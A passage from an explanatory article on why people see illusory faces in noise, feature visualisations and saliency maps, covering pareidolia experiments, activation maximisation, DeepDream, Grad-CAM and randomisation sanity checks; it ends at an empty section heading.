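One model treats a noise image as a sum of M independent patterns, called modes, such as waves of different fineness. Each mode i has a random weight, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵢ. A face template requires a particular weight aᵢ for each mode, and the observer accepts values that miss it by roughly γᵢ, the tolerance. The likelihood that one mode matches the template is then

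P(aᵢ) = exp[−aᵢ² / (2(σᵢ² + γᵢ²))] / √(2π(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)).

For a given aᵢ, this likelihood is largest when σᵢ² + γᵢ² = aᵢ², provided the tolerance is smaller than the required weight. If the random weights vary too little, they rarely get as far from zero as the template requires. If they vary too much, they are spread over so many values that they rarely land near the required one. The likelihood of a complete face is the product of the likelihoods for all M modes, so every extra mode adds another weight that has to match by chance. A very smooth image can't form eyes and a mouth, and a very detailed one could form a perfect face but almost never does.

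The other model uses facial features in place of waves. Imagine a face template with four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and suppose that features of each type turn up at random at an average rate of λ per region. To count as a face, each region must contain exactly one feature of the right type and none of the other three types. The probability of one correct feature is λe^(−λ), and the probability of no wrong ones is e^(−3λ). Multiplying these over four regions gives

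P = λ⁴e^(−16λ).

This probability is largest at λ = 1/4, or one feature of any type per region on average, where it is about 7 in 100,000. At λ = 1 it falls to about 1 in 9 million, because more wrong features fall within the template.

To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people noise images filtered to nine levels of detail. Each person saw 90 different images three times and typed the number of faces in each, from 0 to 9. The researchers told them that there were no correct answers and that any kind of face counted, including animal faces. Larger filter widths let through finer detail, and the average count peaked at a width of 16. Everyone's count peaked at or near that width, including people who reported few faces overall. People kept spending time on the most detailed images, so giving up alone does not explain why their counts fell.

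The test supports the existence of a peak, but this is a fairly general prediction, since almost any template that needs several parts in the right places would produce one. The Gaussian model's agreement with the exact position of the peak is less impressive because the researchers fitted the model to the human data afterwards. The instruction to count faces probably raised the counts at every level of detail, but it is hard to see how it alone could produce a peak in the middle. If the same relation holds for interpretability pictures, smoothing a finely speckled saliency map would make illusory faces more likely, up to a point.

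### How far observers agree

Agreement is easier to study with photographs. Hamilton and colleagues built their FacesInThings dataset by searching a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". They removed pictures of real human and animal faces and kept 5,000 images. One person drew a box around each illusory face and recorded, among other things, how hard it was to spot. The researchers checked the labels for errors but acknowledge that the dataset represents a single annotator's view.

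Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, tested that view on seven other people. They chose 25 images from each of the annotator's three difficulty levels and added 25 control images. The observers tried to find a face in each picture and rated its "faciness". As the annotator's difficulty level rose, the observers found fewer faces, took longer and gave lower ratings, and two face-detection models trained on the dataset gave lower confidence scores.

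The correlation between two observers' ratings averaged 0.70, so one person's ratings account for about half of the variation in another's. That is substantial agreement, but a set chosen to range from easy to hard tends to produce higher correlations than a set of borderline cases would. When the researchers split the data in half, observers' ratings in the two halves correlated at 0.95, which suggests that some people consistently see stronger faces than others.

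People differ at least as much in what they see in noise. Zimmermann and colleagues' nine participants reported faces in between 9% and 44% of the images. Almost all of Paras and Webster's observers relied on eyes, but one marked a nose in 1% of the faces and another in 92%. Mental imagery may account for some of the variation. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* reports that people with more vivid imagery saw more illusory faces in blotchy noise, but not in more uniform white noise. People may also differ in how readily they report a face. According to research summarised in *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, healthy people with more schizophrenia-like traits do not see more illusory faces, but those who score high on some of these traits need less evidence before they report something meaningful in noise.

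One researcher's impression of a face in a visualisation is therefore a poor guide to what others will see, especially when the face is faint.

### Noisy maps with a caption

Interpretability pictures often come with captions, such as a class name or a proposed label for a unit. We can reasonably infer from the noise experiments that the caption "face" would lead more viewers to report a face in a noisy map. People in those experiments found faces or letters in the same noise depending on which they were looking for, and they reported far more faces after the researchers removed the real ones and asked them to answer "face" half the time.

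A caption encourages people to see a face less strongly than these instructions do. An engineer reading a caption isn't asked to judge hundreds of images quickly or told that half of them contain a face, and may treat the caption as a hypothesis to check. Not every cue changes what people see. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, people looked for striped patterns in noise, and the false patterns they reported did not depend on the expectation cues they received. However, they strongly expected to see stripes in general. On average, they believed that only 14% of the trials were pure noise, when half were.

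A direct test would show the same maps to three groups of people, one with the caption "face", one with an unrelated caption and one with no caption. Participants would outline any face they saw, since people can press a button merely to comply. They would then be asked separately what they thought the model had responded to, because a caption could change that answer without changing what they saw.

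## How faces get into feature visualisations

The people in the noise experiments looked at unaltered noise. A feature visualisation also begins as noise, but a program then changes it, often thousands of times, to activate one unit of a network more strongly. A face in the resulting image can come from the unit, from the rules that keep the image looking natural or from the researchers' choices.

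### Activation maximisation

Researchers call the standard procedure activation maximisation. It leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the image:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient. For every pixel and colour, this gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly.
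4. Change all the values a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), step 4 has the formula

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and η is the step size. Software computes the gradient much as it does in training, but follows the calculation all the way back to the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each.

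The procedure finds a peak near its starting point, not necessarily the highest one, so different starting noise could lead to a different picture. This may not matter much in practice. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites a 2009 experiment in which different random starts usually led to the same result.

### Why the plain procedure produces noise

On their own, these steps produce an image that looks like static but activates the unit very strongly. One reason is that hardly any of the vast number of possible images look like photographs, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that do. Another is that many networks shrink the image from layer to layer by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* presents this as an important part of an explanation that is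 still incomplete.

Researchers therefore add a second term and look for the image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x).

The regulariser, R(x), is large when the image has some unwanted property, such as speckle. The constant λ sets how much activation the researcher will give up to reduce R by one. When λ is zero, this is the plain procedure. The objective is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to units that contributed to a classification. *SALVE* (2025) applies a two-penalty version to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using components that are each more likely to stand for one thing.

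The regulariser is one kind of image prior. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle heavily and flat areas not at all. Blurring the image at every step works similarly. Both methods weaken real edges and may make illusory faces more likely, as with a speckled saliency map.

With random shifts, the program moves the image a few pixels before each step and may also turn or resize it slightly. A speckle pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid then stops working, but an eye still activates the unit after moving two pixels. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

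Researchers can also change how the program represents the image. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The program can represent the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescale them so that the fine ones no longer dominate the changes. It can also replace the three colours with mixtures that vary independently. These changes leave the objective the same but alter the route to a peak, and so perhaps which peak the program reaches. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* uses a recent method, MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of photographs and adjusts only how the waves line up.

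These remedies improve texture and colour more than layout. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe pictures full of repeated fragments, such as ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces. They explain that each step strengthens the fragments already present and adds new ones. Since Paras and Webster's observers needed little more than two dark spots to see a face, a viewer may well see one among many separate eyes, even if the unit responds to single eyes rather than faces.

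Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune update the centre of the image more than the edges to get one coherent object. They also start the optimisation from the average of 15 similar training photographs instead of noise. If those photographs were portraits, it would start from a blurred face.

### A learned image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, went further and used a second network as the prior. This generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph. The program adjusts the code instead of the pixels, and maximises

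a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where y is the code, G(y) is the image the generator makes from it, and ‖y‖ is the length of the code as a vector. The small penalty on length (λ = 0.005) discourages extreme codes. The stronger constraint is the generator itself, because an image that it cannot produce can never appear, however strongly it would activate the unit.

The results have natural colours and a sensible overall structure. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, judges them the most natural-looking of the results from seven methods, but notes that this judgement is subjective. But *Feature Visualization* warns that a viewer may be unable to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

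A generator can also make a face unrecognisable. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their generator gave better pictures of most intermediate units than an older method did, but poor ones of human and animal faces. The picture for a unit that does respond to faces might therefore not look like a face.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a unit responds only to pairs of dark, round spots, and the program is choosing between two images. The first has the spots inside a smooth oval, above a curved line, and people see a face in it. The second has similar spots in a grainy texture, and people see no face. The face-like image has an activation of 10.0 and a penalty R of 2, while the texture has an activation of 10.2 and a penalty of 5.

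| λ | Score of the face-like image | Score of the texture | Image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | Texture |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 9.95 | Texture |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 | Face-like image |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 | Face-like image |

The chosen image changes when λ passes about 0.067, although the unit is the same in every row. The oval and the curved line do not increase the unit's activation. They appear in the published picture because the penalty is smaller for smooth shapes than for grain.

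Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a way to separate the two influences. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor is a hidden prior that does not depend on the unit. With λ at 0.5, this prior favours the face-like image by about 4.5 to 1, while the unit's activation favours the texture by about 1.2 to 1.

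The face-like image does activate the unit strongly, but the viewer never sees an alternative without a face. Showing the image without a face that activates the unit most, along with its activation, would make it obvious that the face makes little difference.

### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, Google employees Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published a method that became known as DeepDream. They usually started from a photograph, chose a whole layer instead of one unit, and amplified whatever the layer already responded to.

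*Feature Visualization* gives the objective as the squares of the layer's activations. Squaring explains the amplification because the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a unit with an activation of 3 has three times as much weight in the next change as a unit with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly activates a unit that responds to birds, the first step makes the cloud a little more bird-like. That raises the unit's activation, which gives it more weight in the next step, and eventually a detailed bird appears.

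Mordvintsev and colleagues nicknamed the animals that appeared in their clouds "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". They attribute these to the training images, which were mostly of animals. Dogs are especially common in ImageNet's categories. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note that a network has to tell many breeds apart, and they find units that respond to dogs' ears, legs and particular fur colours. The more of these units a network has, the more ways a faint pattern in a cloud can start turning into a dog.

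The starting photograph also affects what appears. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. A dog's face in a processed cloud is therefore some evidence that the layer has units responding to parts of dogs. It does not identify those units, and it is no evidence that the network would classify the original photograph as a dog.

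### The dumbbell with an arm

In another example from the same article, an unexpected body part was informative. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the category "dumbbell", starting from noise and requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The resulting dumbbells had parts of a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had not learned to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without a lifter.

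The arm is better evidence about the network than a face in a DeepDream cloud. The optimisation began with noise, so no photograph supplied the arm, and nobody had asked for one. A preference for correlated pixels does not favour arms over other smooth shapes. If the explanation is right, covering the arm in real photographs should lower the dumbbell score, which researchers can check. *Inceptionism* does not report that test, so the explanation is promising but not demonstrated.

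Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reason similarly about lawn mowers. If an image optimised for "lawn mower" contains grass, they say, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass as well as to the machine. This inference is weaker with their method than with the dumbbells, because their generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers presumably often stood on grass. They argue that the overall structure of their images does not come from the generator, but the generator can still supply details within a structure that the network helps to select.

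### Faceted visualisation

Some units respond to several different kinds of image. OpenAI reported one in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Plain activation maximisation may mix these or show only one of them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) uses faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme.

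For the face theme, they collected photographs from two sets of face images. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these from ordinary images, using the activations of an earlier layer. The classifier's weights enter a new objective:

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and f turns that list into the activation of the chosen unit, so the first term is the ordinary objective. The list w holds the classifier's weights, which are high for activations typical of faces. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives how fast the unit's activation would rise as each number in g(x) increases. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and the dot means doing the same and then adding up the results.

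Suppose one number in the earlier layer measures eyes, with a value of 4 and a weight of 2 in w. If the unit's activation would rise at a rate of 0.5 as that number rises, the eyes add 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4 to the second term. If the activation doesn't depend on eyes, the rate is zero and they add nothing, so the method doesn't put a face in every unit's picture. But at a rate of 0.1 the eyes still add 0.8, so a unit's picture may be full of eyes even if the unit depends on them only slightly.

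OpenAI's post offers pictures under the headings "any", "text", "face", "logo", "architecture", "indoor" and "nature". A picture under "face" shows what kind of face-like image activates the unit strongly, but it doesn't show that the unit responds more to faces than to buildings or words. The "any" picture is more relevant to that question, and tests with real images are better still.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much a second goal can change a picture. They optimised images for one feature of a vision model while also rewarding the images for matching a fixed text description. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8. As in the invented example above, images that activated the feature about equally looked very different, and the added term determined which one appeared.

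### Which pictures the researchers publish

A researcher who picks the best picture from many runs can end up with an impressive face even when no single run was likely to produce one. Suppose an optimised picture has a 2% chance of looking like a face for reasons unrelated to the unit. If the runs are independent, a researcher who makes five pictures for each of 20 units has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 87%, of getting at least one such face. Readers who see only that picture can't tell how many others the researcher made.

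Researchers often say that they selected the examples they show. *Feature Visualization* states that its examples of random combinations of units were hand-picked for interpretability. In their main overview of CLIP, Goh and colleagues show selected units, each with whichever picture, ordinary or faceted, illustrated it best. They labelled the units after also looking at hundreds of other images, and tests of particular units add further evidence. OpenAI also published visualisations and dataset examples for every unit in one version of CLIP, so readers can look beyond the selection.

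Some selection happens earlier, when researchers choose the settings. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides a useful control and an example of selection. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from what a person sees and hears. Bladon and Bent optimised images for its predictions in seven visual regions, including the fusiform face area. They did not use a learned image generator, because a face in the result might then have come from the generator.

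All five runs for the fusiform face area produced facial features. With the same settings, the other six regions produced edges, curves, streaks or parallel lines. This difference is good evidence that the faces came from the target region and not from the prior alone, though it would be stronger if independent viewers had judged the images without knowing which region each one targeted.

In the published grid of 35 images, however, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the face-area results with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. They disclose this and note that the strongest activation did not clearly correspond to the most face-like image. They recommend choosing representative images by eye. That makes sense for an illustration, but a reader who wants to know how reliably the region yields faces needs the original five images.

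### What realistic pictures add

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 produce much more natural images:

- *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt, from which the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a picture that should activate the chosen units.
- Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in stages. At each stage, they nudge the image towards a higher activation.
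- Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, combine two kinds of generator and modify a code directly, which avoids a separate optimisation for every image. They apply this to artificial networks and to fMRI data from the human visual cortex.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the technique to image generators by adapting optimisation to features inside latent diffusion models, which create images in a compressed form.

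In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues adjust an image until its activations in several layers have nearly the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. This penalises repetition, because a photograph of a dog does not activate the same channel in fifty places. For one standard network, CLIP recognised the intended category in 67% of the VITAL pictures, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also described the VITAL pictures in words closer to the correct category.

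The pictures are more legible, which is useful for output categories, where the right answer is known and a picture of a dog should be recognisable as a dog. For intermediate units, the evidence is harder to interpret. Participants rated how well each picture matched image crops that strongly activated the unit, but the method had used similar crops as its reference. A good match therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the unit responds to everything in the crops. If the crops show faces against grass, both may appear in the picture. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, so the result depends partly on how good those estimates are.

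Realism doesn't guarantee a high activation either. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one feature, its best picture had an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Conversely, Bladon and Bent's optimised image had a predicted face-area activation of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 from the one face photograph they tested.

Even when a realistic picture activates a unit strongly, much of the picture's detail may have nothing to do with the unit. If a unit responds to two eyes at a certain spacing, a generator trained on photographs will probably add skin, hair, a mouth, an expression and a background, because eyes in photographs usually come with them. The portrait makes the unit's response look far more specific than it is. Viewers are then less likely to see a face that isn't there, since the portrait plainly depicts one, but more likely to misjudge what the unit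 responds to.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the generator matters by replacing it with one trained only on 70,000 face photographs. Across 100 features, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation, and acknowledge that even a broad natural-image prior may favour natural-looking pictures over unnatural patterns that the model uses. When their method used a broader generator, four people gave its pictures an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept, compared with 1.92 for MACO at similar activations. These ratings do not show whether the concept came from the unit or the generator.

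Counting faces would help to separate the two. Researchers could produce a few thousand images from the generator alone and a few thousand more while steering it towards a unit, then have viewers mark the faces without knowing which images were steered. If 20% of the unsteered images and 22% of the steered ones contained a face, a face in any one picture would be almost no evidence of what the unit responds to. If the figures were 20% and 90%, steering towards the unit would clearly favour images with faces, though the unit could still be responding to eyes or skin. Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images of each kind for one feature, but they measured the overall difference between the sets and did not count faces.

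## Why saliency maps show faces that the model may not use

The arithmetic behind many saliency maps can carry a face from the photograph into the map, whether or not the model relied on it.

Four common methods can produce saliency maps that show a face the model may not use, each for a different reason. In the formulas below, x is the photograph as a list of pixel values, and S(x) is the model's score for one category, such as "doctor".

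### The plain gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper, presented a saliency map for image classifiers that consists of the gradient alone:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

A saliency map displays the same kind of gradient that activation maximisation uses to change the image. For a model that only adds up weighted pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, so the map is the same for every photograph, whether or not the photograph contains a face.

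A convolutional network's saliency map can show the outlines of a face just because they are edges in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) analyses a tiny network that applies one filter of 3 by 3 pixels, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. Across a smooth cheek, the pattern of positive results stays the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. The pattern changes at an eyelid or the edge of a lip, so the values change there too. Outlines can therefore appear even if the filter is random. The paper suggests only tentatively that the same happens in deeper networks.

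Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges also attract human attention. A map made mostly of edges will tend to look sensible to people, whatever the model is doing.

### Gradient times input

Plain gradients are usually speckled. One remedy is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x.

Suppose a photograph has nine pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two dark pixels at the top are the eyes, and one at the bottom is the mouth. The model's score is half the total brightness, so the gradient is 0.5 at every pixel.

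| Row | Photograph | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Bottom | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 |

The map is the photograph at half brightness, and software that stretches maps to a fixed range before displaying them would remove even that difference. Yet the model cannot recognise faces, because its score would still be 2.7 if we shuffled the nine pixels. The plain gradient would have given an even grey square.

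Each value in the map is exactly what that pixel contributed to the score, and the values add up to 2.7. A viewer makes an error by reading the arrangement of these values as something the model detected.

Adebayo and colleagues tried a similar exercise with real images, multiplying each image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map and produces similar maps whatever the model's weights.

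A popular method called integrated gradients has the same weakness. It averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline x̄, typically all black, to the photograph, and then multiplies by the difference between the two:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

With a black baseline, x − x̄ is simply the photograph.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. An ordinary gradient passes only through units that were active, meaning that their output was above zero. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients. If R is the gradient arriving at a unit from the layer above and f is the unit's activation, the unit passes down

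R × 1[f > 0] × 1[R > 0],

where each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If three active units receive gradients of 2, −3 and 1, the ordinary method passes on all three, while guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 1.

This small change makes the maps much cleaner. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the clarity comes largely from copying the photograph. They began with a simple network whose weights are random, so that it has learned nothing:

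1. The network compares each small patch of the photograph, y, with many random filters. A filter w is active if w · y is positive, which means that it resembles the patch at least slightly.
2. In every other respect the filters differ at random. Averaging them cancels the differences and keeps the resemblance. If the filter weights have standard deviation c and inactive filters count as zero, the average is (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖, which has the same pattern of light and dark as the patch.
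3. The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by a later weight that is as likely to be negative as positive. The copies cancel, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so the copies add up.
4. Putting all the patches back in their places gives approximately the original photograph.

The proof needs many filters, but the number is manageable when the filters are small. In the experiments, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail from VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with random weights. The reproductions were much worse from networks in which every unit takes the whole image as input, and even 70,000 such units could not match 64 small filters.

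In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph, because the trained filters ignore some patches, such as plain background. The map therefore reflects something the network learned, but it barely depends on the category it is supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the trained network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a lot, but the guided map stayed almost the same. For a portrait, the guided maps for "doctor" and "nurse" would probably show much the same face.

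### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that works on the channels of a late layer instead of on pixels. Each channel k has a grid of activations, Aᵏ, with Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to give the channel a single weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

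In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 positions. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colour. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each value covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is usually too coarse to show an eyelid or a lip. The facial features in such a figure come from the photograph underneath.

A smooth patch of red over the middle of almost any portrait will look like a convincing explanation. The 2023 paper *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* warns that centring a heatmap on the face could produce compelling pictures without any analysis of the model.

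Averaging the gradients can also highlight a face that later layers don't use. For example, a channel might have an activation of 4 over each of two faces, one at the top of a photograph and one at the bottom. If later layers use only the top half, with a gradient of 1 there and 0 at the bottom, the average gradient is 0.5 and both faces get a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that saliency maps can highlight parts of an image that a model cannot use. They prevented a network from using the lowest 24% of each image. Its top five guesses still included the right category 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version. They gave it images with one animal at the top and another of the same kind in the part it could not use, and Grad-CAM highlighted both. The Euclidean norm of the map in the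 unusable strip averaged about 22% of the norm for the whole image.

A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the results. In the example with two faces, it would give scores of 4 and 0, and in the experiment it gave the unusable strip exactly zero. But it blanked out the lower 61% of the image, including areas that could affect the output.

### Testing the maps on randomised models

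If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is gone. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first version, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. They also randomised single layers and left the rest unchanged. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised its training set with more than 95% accuracy, but it could only guess on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining a learned connection between images and labels.

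| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative scores were scrambled, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the object |

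Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The methods that multiply by the input had mixed results. In one series of maps, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after the researchers randomised layer after layer. The correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they kept the signs of the scores, but stayed high when they ignored them, as many published heatmaps do.

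They also put some of the photographs through an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that involves no model. Its output looked strikingly like several of the saliency maps. An analyst who already expects the model to use the face could easily take the outline of a face as confirmation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) examines maps meant to explain where a detector placed the edges of a box around an object in a photograph. One map highlighted hands, eyes and a face, which seem a reasonable basis for the decision. One of the detectors failed the randomisation test, so for that detector, even a plausible highlight like this is poor evidence that its learned weights affected the map.

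### Objections to the test

Later researchers accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputed what the randomisation test can establish. One early objection was to discarding the signs of the attribution values, and integrated gradients passed the test when other researchers kept them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of photographs had biased the results of earlier sanity checks. If an image contains a single centred object, as a portrait does, a correct map should highlight that object, but a map from a random network may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from a trained and a random network therefore don't prove that the method is insensitive to what the network has learned.

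They built tasks in which the correct saliency map would look different. In one, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Another task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In these tests guided backpropagation mostly highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

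This contradicts Nie and colleagues less than it seems to. They had found that trained filters decide which patches guided backpropagation recovers, and networks trained on different tasks have different filters. Guided backpropagation did poorly at distinguishing between categories within one trained network. A guided map may therefore show that a network trained to name digits ignores shapes, and still be useless for telling why a network chose "nurse" over "doctor".

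Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the usual similarity measures favour noise. A method that drew a new random pattern each time would do extremely well, because any two of its maps would be unrelated. Second, randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones working. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 onwards, maps from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation still marked facial features and a hat, but not skin or grass. This is reasonable, because no later layer can use the grass if the early layers don't respond to it.

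They also compared methods by blurring the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses much of the earlier ranking. But a map that only outlines the main object could also do well on this test, since blurring that object usually hurts the classification. The result shows that guided maps often highlight areas that matter to the model's output, but the maps could still be partial copies of the photograph.

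Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the model affects the map at all, not to rank methods that pass. Their point about the early layers is no defence of a method that reproduces the photograph when every layer is random, as Nie and colleagues found with guided backpropagation.

### How researchers use the test now

Geirhos and colleagues recount that the failures encouraged researchers to develop more reliable saliency methods. The test has also become a routine minimum check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, from 2025, applies it to a newer type of network and finds that the maps change a great deal when all the weights are random. The result can depend on how the weights are shuffled. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, also from 2025, shuffling the weights from the last layer backwards left correlations of −0.24 to 0.28 with the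 original map, while shuffling one layer at a time left a correlation as high as 0.92.

A cheaper version compares how complex the maps are, instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, another 2025 paper, gives its score as

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained,

where ξ is a measure of a map's complexity. If the trained model's map has a complexity of 4 and the random model's map has 6, the score is 0.5. This goes some way towards answering the objection about noise. A method that outputs pure noise would score about zero, because its maps are equally complex for both models. So would a method that copies the photograph every time.

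Two applied papers from 2026, *AgroVisNet* on plant diseases and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* on hand signs, warn that a plausible-looking map is no evidence of what the network uses. Both randomised the last part of the network and found that Grad-CAM's maps became almost uniform. Both also added tests that remove or restore parts of the image. In the sign-language paper, a related method produced neat maps tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand. The paper judged the broader maps more accurate because its network combined evidence from the whole hand. A map that neatly outlined the eyes in a face would call for similar caution.

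### Hot spots that happen to look like a face

Face pareidolia in the strict sense would mean seeing a face in the saliency map when there is none in the photograph. For example, the heatmap for a photograph of a kitchen might have two hot spots on the cupboards and a third on the worktop below, which a viewer might see as eyes and a mouth. The experiments above are not evidence that people see such illusory faces, because the bird, the cat and the facial features were in the photographs.

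A Grad-CAM map often consists of a few smooth blobs, and people could plausibly see a face in them, since the noise experiments suggest that little more than two well-placed spots is needed. The colour scheme might matter as well. Paras and Webster's observers usually took dark spots for eyes, so a map that shows high scores as dark patches on a pale background could look more face-like than the same map with bright patches on black. Redrawing the map in the opposite colours, or moving its hot spots around, would be an easy way to test how much of the face depends on the display, because neither change affects what the model computed.

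### Covering or altering the face

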